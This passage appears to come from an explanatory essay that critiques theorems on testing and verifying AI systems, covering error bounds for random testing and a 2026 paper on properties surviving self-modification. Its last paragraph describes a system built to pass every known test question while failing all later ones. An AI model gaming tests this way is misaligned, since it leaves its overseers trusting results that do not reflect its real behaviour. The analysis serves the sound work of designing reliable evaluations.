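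For breadth alone, the inequality itself is false. Suppose the testers try a single task and say "yes" if the agent passes it. The agent fails a share m₀ of the tasks under the distribution where it qualifies, and a larger share m₁ under the other. The probability of a correct "yes" under the first plus the probability of a correct "no" under the second is (1 − m₀) + m₁, which is more than 1 because m₁ is larger than m₀.

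A slightly weaker version is true. If one distribution puts exactly 5% of its weight on the failed task and another puts 5.0001%, the probability of any result over 1,000 tests differs between them by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the sum is at most 1.001. Even closer distributions bring this limit as near to 1 as you like.

The corrected theorem shows only that testing can't reliably classify an agent that is almost exactly at the limit. Agents further from the limit can be classified with fewer tasks. If testers accept a 5% risk of error in each direction, they need about 1,300 random tasks to tell a failure rate of 4% from one of 6%, and about 130,000 to tell 4.9% from 5.1%.

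### Systems that change themselves

A test result or proof applies to the version of the system examined. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) distinguishes checking a fixed system from predicting whether a property will survive when the system rewrites itself. The paper is about safety, but its argument about self-modification covers any property of input–output behaviour that meets its conditions, so it can apply to matching humans when there is no time limit.

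He accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for a fixed, finite system, though the search may take far too long to carry out. Checking a property across all possible finite systems can be undecidable, because there are infinitely many of them. He also cites the result for a single finite system to support the idea that people can check each version of a changing system. That support is weak, because his changing systems are programs that can receive infinitely many inputs, which exhaustive search can't cover.

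His main theorem about change makes four assumptions:

1. An algorithm turns each program into its successor.
2. The successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, not on how someone wrote its code.
3. A program that never answers anything lacks the property, and so does its successor.
4. At least one program with the property has a successor without it.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change preserves its status, meaning that the program and its successor either both have the property or both lack it. Gumbau Mezquita proves this by applying Rice's theorem to the preservation of status, and the proof is valid. However, the second assumption is strong, because two programs can give the same answers using very different code, and a system that edits its own code might change them in different ways.

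He then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to have the property will keep it. This doesn't follow, because the theorem covers all programs, not just those known to have the property. In his own example, the property is halting on every input, and the successor can halt only on input 0. Every system with the property therefore loses it at the next step, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for these systems.

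His conclusion is true for some other rules of change. Suppose the property is answering question 0 correctly, and the successor answers question 0 with whatever the current system answers to question 1. Knowing that the current system gets question 0 right doesn't show whether the successor will, because that requires finding out whether the current system ever answers question 1, which is a halting problem.

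Gumbau Mezquita also says that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But designers can choose which changes to allow. For example, a system might answer only when a fixed proof checker accepts its proof. If it can rewrite the part that searches for proofs but not the checker, it stays accurate through every change, even as it solves more instances. It can also keep every instance it could already solve by running the old search alongside the new one. If it matched humans before the change, it still does afterward, provided there is no time limit. With a limit, sharing time between the two searches could make it miss some answers. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that restricting the permitted changes can take a system outside his theorem, while somewhat reducing its ability to improve itself.

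A system that changes over time can pass every test and still fail on infinitely many questions at every stage. In another of his constructions, testers at stage t ask questions 0 to t, and the system answers those correctly and all later ones wrongly. This works because the system's designer knows the questions in advance. If testers draw new instances at random after each change, the limit of 3 divided by the number of tests applies to the new version. A system that changes every day would need to pass 300 new tests a day, with no failures, to keep that limit at 1%. It would also have to wait for the results before starting work, or people would be relying on an untested version.
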